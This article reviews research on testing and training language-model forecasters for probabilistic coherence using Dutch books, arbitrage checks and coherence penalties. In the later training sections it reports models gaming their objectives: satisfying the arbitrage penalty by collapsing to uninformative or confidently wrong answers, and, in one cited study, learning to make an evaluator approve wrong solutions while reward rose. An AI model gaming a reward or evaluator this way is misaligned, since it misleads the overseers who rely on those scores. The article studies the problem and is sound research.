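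The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations of the different versions of each. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of positions. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced its failures only three- to sevenfold, depending on the check. An algorithm designed to search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

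They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule (the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1) in 11 percent of pairs, compared with 53 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap was much smaller on questions linked by Bayes' rule, at 59 percent against 69 percent. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures to 3 percent, but its failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17 percent. Both models are now obsolete, but fixing one kind of inconsistency without affecting another has remained difficult.

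### Arbitrage against a market maker

Each of these checks had its own scale, so adding up the violations made no sense. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by measuring every violation in money. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker with b = 1, and calculate the largest profit an arbitrageur can guarantee.

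They apply this metric to ten checks, including:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- **Consequence:** if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- **Conditional:** the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both.
- **Expected evidence:** the probability of A equals the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by how likely B is.

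For negation the profit has an exact formula. Suppose the model gives p to a claim and p′ to its negation. The arbitrageur moves the price of the claim to x and the price of the negation to 1 − x. If the claim is true, the two trades together earn

$$\ln\frac{x}{p} + \ln\frac{x}{1-p'},$$

and if it is false they earn

$$\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} + \ln\frac{1-x}{p'}.$$

Raising x increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. Solving for x gives a profit of

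$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right).$$

Model C gave 0.6 to both "rain" and "no rain", so the arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.5. Whether or not it rains, the arbitrageur loses 0.18 on one contract and gains 0.22 on the other, for a sure profit of 0.04. Selling one contract of each kind at fixed prices gave a sure profit of 0.20.

Because a language model's answers may vary slightly from one run to the next, Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the profit is at least 0.01. This is roughly the profit when a model gives one major party a 0.5 chance of winning a presidential election and the other 0.6. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. If a model gives 0.89 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation, the total is also off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057.

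By this standard, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58 percent of negation checks and 56 percent of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites.

To test whether these failures are related to accuracy, the researchers compared the violations of several models, prompted in different ways, with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation in this table means that forecasters with more violations, or more exam errors, tended to have worse Brier scores.

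| Measure | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it is the highest of forty correlations for individual checks, all based on a small group of forecasters. The combined arbitrage metric predicts accuracy only a little better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, some of the correlation presumably arises because better models are better at most things.

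The conditional check could still plausibly do better than the negation check. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 the forecaster gives for both events happening.

We also can't infer from a correlation across models what happens when one model is changed. When the researchers corrected a model's forecasts with the arbitrageur's prices, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used but not reliably more accurate. Conversely, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast reduced its arbitrage violations by 15 percent overall but increased its negation violations by 46 percent.

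### The largest Dutch book on a set of questions

A model can pass every check on small groups of questions and still be incoherent over the whole set. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed looking for the best Dutch book against all the answers at once. Answers are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them, so a model that passes this test will pass every other test of coherence on the same answers.

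Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put the proposal into practice. They first divide the possible outcomes into the finest cases that the questions can distinguish, which they call atoms. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if claim i is true in atom j and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the number of contracts the arbitrageur buys on claim i, with negative numbers for sales. The arbitrageur's best guaranteed profit is

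$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The inner minimum finds the worst atom for the arbitrageur, and the outer maximum finds the bets with the best worst case. The constraint caps the total number of contracts, bought or sold, at one. This is a linear program, a type of problem computers solve quickly. Against Model C, the maximum is 0.10, reached by selling half a contract on each claim.

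A real example from their data involves three questions about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The arbitrageur buys a third of a contract on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a contract on the wide one. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, so the arbitrageur keeps a third of the difference, or 0.01113.

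The same number is also the model's distance from coherence, meaning the smallest e for which the model could become coherent without changing any probability by more than e. Here, raising the two narrow probabilities and lowering the wide one by 0.01113 each gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, so the narrow probabilities sum to the wide one, up to rounding.

The proof takes three steps:

1. An average is never lower than its lowest term. The arbitrageur's worst case over atoms is therefore the same as the worst case over all probability distributions π on the atoms. Each π corresponds to a coherent forecast, Mπ.
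2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order of the choices to be reversed, so that π comes first and the bets second.
3. An arbitrageur who already knows π does best by putting the whole stake on the claim where Mπ and the model's forecast differ most. The worst π for the arbitrageur makes this largest difference as small as possible.

In symbols,

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ |(M\pi)_i - p_i|.$$

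### How much fifteen models lost

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about all 14 combinations that include at least one range but not all four. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

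The sample covered 100 stock-days between August and December 2025, and the whole study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. About 95 percent of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The two economists used this model for all their variations on the basic test.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent model. A bettor could have made an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against it, of which rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994. Making its answers coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. A forecaster who answered 50 percent to all 14 questions would have lost 0.25 per unit staked.

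Newer or generally more capable models weren't always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least with the default reasoning settings.

Profits differed about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed by a statistically clear margin in profit, compared with 32 in Brier score.

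The narrow range of Brier scores may reflect the difficulty of predicting the stock market more than any similarity between the models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives an event's correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). If the scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the base rates of the 14 events would average about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Doing much better than this is very hard when predicting the next day's return. Accuracy might separate the models more clearly in an easier domain. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns during training, which would improve their Brier scores.

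### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

The arbitrageur's profits rose by 0.0024 when Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day. Some increase is unsurprising, since the arbitrageur can ignore new questions and so adding them can never reduce the largest Dutch book. But this increase was larger than GPT-OSS-120B's entire loss in the basic test.

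A fairer comparison keeps the number of questions the same. Each set had eight questions, four about one stock alone and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four joint questions together covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed sets, the joint questions belonged to different single-stock events. Losses on linked sets were 0.0010 higher on average than on dispersed sets, and losses on similar sets covering two days were 0.0021 higher.

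The wording of the prompt had larger effects. The researchers inserted a short note from the user, and most of the seven notes they tried made the model significantly less coherent. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but gave a gut feeling of "around 70%".

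A user's optimism about a stock might be weak evidence that it will rise. A model that treats it as evidence should raise its probability of a rise and lower its probability of a fall by the same amount, so the two stay coherent. Suggesting a figure of 70 percent can harm coherence more, since it may pull the model's answers to a question and to its opposite in the same direction.

Useful information could also make the model less coherent. Showing it how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but telling it to count them itself made coherence much worse, perhaps because it counted or adjusted differently in each session. A news headline about the company also increased the losses.

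Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so averaging the runs helped only slightly. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt helped most, reducing the losses almost to the level of rounding error.

This last result shows that GPT-OSS-120B evidently can make probabilities add up when it is given the related questions together. When it is given only one, it doesn't work out the probabilities it would give for the others. An arbitrageur who can open fresh sessions wins money because of that, but the Dutch book isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the rules of probability or the stock market.

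Whether separate sessions should count as one bettor is also debatable. Andrews suggests giving the model the same role in every question, since answers given in different roles needn't agree. The basic test does this, and its separate sessions match the way people use chatbots.

The method works just as well on questions that won't resolve for years. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, it lost between 0.0070 and 0.0080, three to four times as much as on the next day's return.

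### Why incoherence costs accuracy

Model C's penalty showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved before anybody knows the outcome. To see where the improvement comes from, suppose a model gives 0.60 to a claim and 0.70 to its negation. The two probabilities add up to 1.30, so subtract 0.15 from each to get 0.45 and 0.55. The total squared error falls by the same amount in both cases:

| | Error of (0.60, 0.70) | Error of (0.45, 0.55) | Improvement |
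|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.650 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.045 |
| Claim false | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.450 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.045 |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane summarize de Finetti's geometric explanation in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The forecast's two probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on the line (its projection) brings it closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, this reduces the squared error by the squared length of the move, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

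With more claims, the coherent forecasts form a many-sided solid instead of a line. Its corners are the possible outcomes, and the coherent forecast nearest to an incoherent one is still closer to every corner than the incoherent one is. The argument extends to all continuous, strictly proper scoring rules, although the meaning of "nearest" changes with the rule.

The guaranteed improvement is a squared distance, so small inconsistencies reduce accuracy very little. In the stock example with a sure profit of 0.01113, the guaranteed improvement in Brier score from projection is at most 0.01113², or 0.00012. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement averages at least 0.0028, a noticeable part of the 0.019 difference between the best and worst Brier scores in the study. An arbitrage test can therefore reveal clear differences between models whose incoherence barely affects their accuracy.

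The guarantee also applies only to the total error, so an individual forecast can get worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event implies the first, so projection moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, projection moves the first forecast away from the correct value and the second closer to it.

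GPT-5.1 made forecasts for 1,587 questions, each with a group of related questions added to reveal inconsistencies. Projection removed all the inconsistencies and improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8 percent. Prompting a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it for the task, also removed all the inconsistencies but made the Brier score 4.0 percent worse.

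Yuan and colleagues improved the score more, by 9.3 percent, with a model trained to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent, about the same as from projection. Logic can show that two forecasts conflict, but it usually can't determine which one to change without evidence.

### Why coherence doesn't bring accuracy

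A forecaster who is certain of one well-defined future is perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. An arbitrageur can't build a Dutch book against this person, no matter how many questions the arbitrageur asks.

On the 14 stock questions, this dogmatic forecaster would put probability 1 on the highest range. Whenever the return fell in another range, 8 of the 14 answers would be completely wrong, giving a Brier score of 0.57. If one return in six landed in the highest range, the average score would be about 0.48. The forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything is far more accurate, with a score of 0.25, but loses 0.25 per unit staked to an arbitrageur.

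In the reverse case, a model knows the answer but can still be exploited. This example is adapted from Kato (2026), *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. Suppose a model always knows whether it will rain tomorrow. Asked about rain, it correctly answers 1 or 0. Asked about "no rain", it answers 0.5 every day, in a town where it rains on half the days. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two prices add up to 1.5 or 0.5, so an arbitrageur who trades one contract of each kind wins 0.50 a day, more than twice what Model C loses. The arbitrageur's profit reveals the inconsistency, but the examiner would learn that the model knows tomorrow's weather only by checking its answers about rain against the outcomes.

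However, incoherence can sometimes prove miscalibration. Kato shows that if every answer is calibrated, the *average* answers must be coherent. The model in the last example passes this test because its answers average 0.5 and 0.5. Model C's answers average 0.6 and 0.6, which is incoherent, so an examiner can conclude that it is miscalibrated without observing the weather. In tests of four text classifiers and decision models on two datasets, Kato proved some miscalibration in all seven model-dataset combinations that reached the main study. A result of zero would have meant only that this method couldn't prove any.

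### Dutch books over time

The bets so far have all been against probabilities given at one time. A model can also be incoherent in how it updates its probabilities. Its probability of rain today should equal the probability it expects to give, on average, after seeing tomorrow's evidence. Statisticians call this condition the martingale property.

Suppose a model prices a contract on Saturday's rain at 0.6 today. A new weather report is due tomorrow, and the model thinks it equally likely to be wet or dry. After a wet report the model would change its price to 0.7, and after a dry one to 0.3, so its expected price tomorrow is 0.5. An opponent who knows this can make three trades, each at a price the model considers fair:

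1. Today, sell the model the contract on Saturday's rain for 0.6.
2. Also today, pay the model 0.5 for a contract that will pay out tomorrow's price of the rain contract.
3. Tomorrow, collect that payout and use it to buy the rain contract back.

The opponent keeps 0.10 whatever the report says and whether or not it rains. The philosopher David Lewis devised this kind of argument, and Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, worked out how much an opponent can take. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the model's current probability and the probability it expects to have after the update. If the model must always hold enough money to cover the largest possible payouts on the contracts it has sold, the largest sure loss is

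$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

of its starting wealth. In the example D is 0.1. A model with wealth of 1 that trades α contracts loses 0.1α, and must have at least α left to cover what it has sold. The most it can trade is therefore 1/1.1 contracts, which costs it 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent of its wealth. Since D can't exceed 1, no opponent can guarantee taking more than half.

Researchers have begun to test language models for this kind of incoherence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way further reasoning will move it. If a model that starts above 50 percent tends to end higher, it is probably entrenching its first opinion instead of responding to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model's beliefs as it reads a growing series of its own answers.

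Reason and colleagues studied the practical effects of incoherent updating in other kinds of models, mostly approximations to Bayesian inference. Accuracy and coherence often didn't go together. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, had the best log score on seven of eight datasets, but on the classification datasets it was at least ten times as incoherent as an approximation that was generally less accurate.

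In their main experiment on the effects of incoherence, a model had to choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for the value of new data always agree if the model is coherent. For eight approximate models facing 1,000 artificial tasks, the formulas led to different choices in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The formulas diverged further for more incoherent models, but incoherence did not predict how much a disagreement lowered the log score. That depended mainly on how accurate the model had been to begin with. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet when the formulas disagreed, the worse choice lowered one model's log score by more than eight times as much as the other's.

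## Training language models against a trader

A Dutch-book test needs no answer key, so a developer could run it throughout training and reward a model for losing less to the arbitrageur. But a model can stop losing without learning anything about the world. Researchers have tried increasingly direct versions of this idea, starting with a program that corrects a model's forecasts without training the model.

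### Repairing forecasts after the fact

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster around the arbitrageur from their consistency checks. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It writes a logically related question, such as the negation or a paraphrase.
2. It asks the model for a probability on each question separately.
3. It finds the prices to which an arbitrageur would move both probabilities.
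4. It reports the new price of the original question.

For a paraphrase, the new price is the average of the two probabilities on the log-odds scale, so 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.55.

One repair doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program compares the first question with the second and answers 0.55, but it compares the second with the third and answers 0.65, so the two answers still differ by 0.1. Applying the program to its own output narrows the gap, but the number of model calls grows quickly. One round of all ten checks takes 49 calls, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few combinations, using GPT-4o mini.

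| Check repaired (four rounds) | Average violation of that check, before and after | Average violation over all ten checks (0.030 before) | Brier score (0.185 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. But repairing negation more than doubled violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the model more exploitable overall and its forecasts less accurate.

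When an arbitrageur can make a sure profit from a model's forecasts for a question and its negation, correcting both forecasts is guaranteed to improve their combined log score, but not each score individually. ArbitrageForecaster reports only the corrected forecast for the original question. If the model is less accurate on negatively worded questions, as seems likely here, mixing in its answer to the negation makes that forecast worse.

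Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well on the measure without forecasting any better. One remedy they suggest is an adversary that keeps generating new checks that the model is likely to do badly on.

### The case for a penalty without labels

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews argues for penalizing the largest Dutch book on a whole set of questions. If this penalty reaches zero, the set contains no inconsistencies. Repairing one check at a time doesn't guarantee this, as ArbitrageForecaster's results on conditionals illustrate.

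Besides needing no labelled answers, the penalty shrinks gradually as the answers become more coherent, which gives training a direction to follow. The developer can also word one problem in several ways and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. Andrews and Sarkar add that an exact penalty may be less noisy than a reward from another trained model.

Andrews extends the argument from beliefs to choices. Suppose a model playing a shopper buys basket X on a day when basket Y is cheaper, and buys Y on a day when X is cheaper. If the shopper always prefers having more, no stable preferences can explain both purchases. An adversary could make money by trading the baskets back and forth with the model. But the adversary's possible profit may jump when the model's choices change only slightly, which Andrews considers a drawback for training. He discusses measuring instead how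 far the shopper's budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared.

Andrews doesn't recommend training on coherence alone. A perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, so he describes the penalties as tools for "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective".

### Reinforcement learning from exploitation

Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with such a penalty in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026). In their method, reinforcement learning from exploitation (RLE), the model answers groups of questions that follow four logical templates and is penalized for any Dutch book against its answers. They compared RLE with fine-tuning on the Brier score, which requires labelled answers. RLE made the model's confidence more coherent, both on questions like those in training and on different ones.

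RLE trains for coherence, so the comparison favors it. The comparison doesn't establish whether the model knew more after training, or whether it could better tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

CoherenceBench, which the researchers introduced with RLE, measures these properties separately. It tests whether a model's confidence obeys the laws of probability, stays the same when a question is reworded, and is higher for correct answers. The same three researchers applied these tests to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026).

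When asked for its confidence in an answer, the model nearly always gave a number close to 1. This helped it on two-step questions, where confidence in the final answer should equal the product of the confidences in the two steps. A model that always gives 1 passes this test because 1 × 1 = 1, and the average gap between the final confidence and the product was only 0.06.

But the model was also nearly certain of several different answers to the same question. Its confidence in these answers should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. An arbitrageur could sell it a contract on each answer, collect about 6, and pay out at most 1. Its stated confidence also did a poor job of separating correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

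The researchers also estimated confidence by counting how often the model repeated an answer in 16 attempts. This estimate ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 83 percent of the time, but it looked much less coherent on two-step questions. The average gap was 0.26, and in 31 percent of cases the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step when it was given the first step's answer. A penalty on two-step questions alone would therefore have favored the less informative measure of confidence.

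RLE's results are best treated as preliminary. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* leaves the method out and calls fine-tuning directly against this kind of violation "unexplored".

### A ladder of traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments and proposes exploitability as a definition of understanding. By this definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader limited to bets on k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. The trader's stakes may total at most one contract.

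Raising the limit k makes the trader more capable. With k = 2, the trader can compare a claim with its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. With k = 3, it can also exploit conjunctions and chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, so A is higher than C".

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to "A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C", and only 0.3 to "A is higher than C". It prices each negation at one minus the price of the claim, so a trader limited to two claims cannot guarantee a profit. A trader who can use three claims sells the first two contracts, buys the third, and receives a net 1.5. If both sold contracts pay out, the bought one does too, so the trader never owes more than 1 and keeps at least 0.5. If total stakes are capped at 1, the guaranteed profit is 1/6.

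For any fixed k, a computer can check all possible bets in polynomial time in the number of claims. Checking for complete coherence is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem of that kind. Dragonevskiy concludes that a model with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some rung of the ladder. He also predicts that training against traders on one rung will make a model coherent on new examples from that rung, but not on the rung above.

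Another of Dragonevskiy's theorems concerns long chains of reasoning. Suppose a model gives its starting claim a probability of 0.95 and takes ten steps, each using one more premise priced at 0.99. The doubts add up to at most 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15, so a coherent model must give the conclusion at least 0.85. A trader can exploit a price below 0.85, but generally not one above it, because the conclusion might be true for some other reason. The theorem therefore doesn't support Dragonevskiy's inference that a trader could profit from a model that is overconfident about its conclusion.

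### Two authors with different styles

Dragonevskiy traces one kind of incoherence to the usual practice of training language models to predict existing text. Suppose two authors each write half of a collection of texts. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 80 percent of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80 percent of the time.

A model that predicts these texts perfectly will affirm the claim with probability 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A trader can sell it a contract at 0.8, buy the same contract back at 0.2, and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. In general, if each author uses their favorite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ.

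Dragonevskiy gives the trader's profit as ρ, which assumes the trader buys one contract and sells one. The rest of the paper caps trades at one contract in total, so the trader can buy only half a contract and sell half. The profit is then ρ/2, or 0.30 in the example.

A larger model or more text wouldn't remove this incoherence, because the two prices are already the best possible predictions. Ordinary training never compares a model's answers to the same question in two styles, so Dragonevskiy argues that developers need to add a term that compares them.

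One could object that the model is behaving rationally, since style is evidence about which author is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees but replies that once people use the model to answer questions, their choice of style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. This seems right for most factual questions. Still, the trader's win in this example isn't evidence that the model lacks information, because the model may accurately represent what both authors think. The trader profits because people treat predictions of text as credences.

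### What the trader won before training

Dragonevskiy first measured four small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The questions covered fictional entities and real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights. He used Russian yes-or-no, English true-or-false and Russian numbered-choice formats, and took each model's credence from the probabilities of its first answer token.

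He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median sure profit was below 0.05 for every model. The medians were 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and 0.019 for SmolLM3. By this standard, the models had almost no exploitable incoherence within a single question format.

Dragonevskiy accepted that result and looked for exploitability elsewhere. Bets between the Russian yes-or-no format and the English true-or-false format won an average of 0.15 from the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 from the middle one, 0.06 from the largest and 0.07 from SmolLM3. A profit of 0.15 under the stake cap means the two prices differed by 0.30 on average. These figures are weaker evidence than the registered test because he chose the comparison after seeing the data. The two formats also use different languages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format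 from the effect of language.

Some of the apparent incoherence came from a measurement error. In the first run, one Cyrillic answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted some answers. Dragonevskiy found the error because the bets across formats were suspiciously profitable.

The 7-billion-parameter model's losses were concentrated in a few subjects. On negations and paraphrases, the trader's median profit was zero for capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The maximum is 0.50, so the model was typically almost certain of contradictory answers. Dragonevskiy suggests that the model contradicted itself on facts it didn't know well. That is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter model had a median loss of zero even on mountains and rivers, and it is unlikely to know more geography than the larger model.

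### Adding the trader to training

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on true and false statements. A control group trained only on these statements, while the other group trained with an added penalty equal to the largest guaranteed profit a trader could make from a bet on two claims. For a claim priced at p and its negation priced at p′, this profit is |p + p′ − 1|/2. For the same claim in two formats, it is half the difference between the two prices.

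On statements the model hadn't seen in training, the penalty cut the median loss on negations about a hundredfold compared with the control group. But two of the four runs fell to chance accuracy on simple chain questions (A is bigger than B, B is bigger than C, so which is bigger, A or C?).

In these runs, the model had learned to satisfy the trader without tracking the truth. It collapsed in one of two ways, either giving every claim a probability of 0.5 or giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. The theorem that projection improves the Brier score doesn't rule this out, because projection moves a forecast to the *nearest* coherent one, whereas a training penalty is equally low for any coherent forecast, however far away.

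The second experiment added a Brier score on claims whose truth was known, which also penalized the model for being wrong. Dragonevskiy didn't apply it to claims about fictional entities, for which 0.5 is the honest answer.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Before training | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts and trader (4 runs) | Facts, trader and truth score (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
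| Average loss across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, the minimum Dragonevskiy had set, and the experiment met all its other criteria. The truth score may not fully explain this result, because the main runs also used a weaker trader penalty, and Dragonevskiy now kept the best checkpoint from each run, judged partly by its accuracy on facts. Four runs with the original, stronger penalty also did well, so the weaker penalty was probably not essential.

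The ladder's prediction was less accurate. In all ten runs, training on pairs of claims also reduced losses on transitive chains, which involve three claims. In the first experiment, losses on conjunctions, another three-claim pattern, hadn't clearly changed. Dragonevskiy suggests that the improvement spreads to other claims that use the same words.

A later test removed the trader but kept the truth score. Losses across formats were then no better than in the control group, so that improvement came from the trader. On negations, the truth score alone reduced the median loss from 0.282 to 0.118, and the trader accounted for the rest of the reduction.

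Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network that had to learn to find profitable bets. The network chose among four genuine Dutch books and four decoys without being told which was which, and learned to put 75 percent of its budget on the genuine ones. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact calculation, but its accuracy on chain questions was only 74 percent.

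The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. Losses on negations fell to zero, but losses across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the required halving. One of the four runs collapsed to 51 percent accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Weakening the trader penalty or strengthening the truth score later produced four healthy runs, but each setting had only two runs.

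Similar collapses occur when developers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) describes how the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, because the most popular answer stays the most popular.

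A small share of true answers may be enough to keep a model's accuracy from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's yes-or-no judgments of its solutions. Late in training, its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented this.

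### Near-zero exploitability and near-total confidence

Dragonevskiy later re-examined the original, untrained models to find out why the larger ones had been so hard to exploit. He scored how informative each answer was, with 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost everything. Even on the type of question where it was least confident, nine in ten of its answers were probabilities of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored near 1, while the smallest model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

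This confidence can't all come from knowledge, since some of the questions were about fictional entities. SmolLM3, by contrast, had much higher confidence on real subjects than on fictional ones. The pattern in the Qwen models may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from their size.

A near-certain model can be coherent and ignorant, like the forecaster who was sure that every stock would rise by 150 percent. Suppose a model ranks mountains by height alphabetically, giving 0.99 to "A is higher than B" whenever A comes first in the alphabet and 0.01 otherwise. These prices fit a probability distribution that puts 99 percent on alphabetical order and 1 percent on the reverse, so no arbitrageur can make a sure profit from them. If alphabetical order is right half the time, the model's Brier score is 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

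Under a logarithmic market maker with b = 1, a trader who knows the heights would win an average of 2.31 per question from the alphabetical model and 0.69 from a model that always answers 0.5. A low loss to an arbitrageur can therefore be evidence of knowledge only if the examiner also checks some answers against the truth. Measuring confidence helps to explain a low loss, but it can't distinguish a model that knows the heights from one that confidently answers by alphabetical order.

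Training on real outcomes seems a safer way to make a model coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a small forecasting model without a coherence penalty, and the training still reduced arbitrage violations by 75 percent on conjunctions, 67 percent on implications and 33 percent on paraphrases, though not on negations.

Training against the trader can also make the trader less useful as a test. The 7-billion-parameter model's contradictions about mountains and rivers were a clue that it didn't know the answers. Moving those prices to 0.5 would reflect that ignorance. But training could instead make the model consistently certain of one answer, which would remove the contradictions and leave the trader no way to detect that the model didn't know.

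## Logical induction and beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

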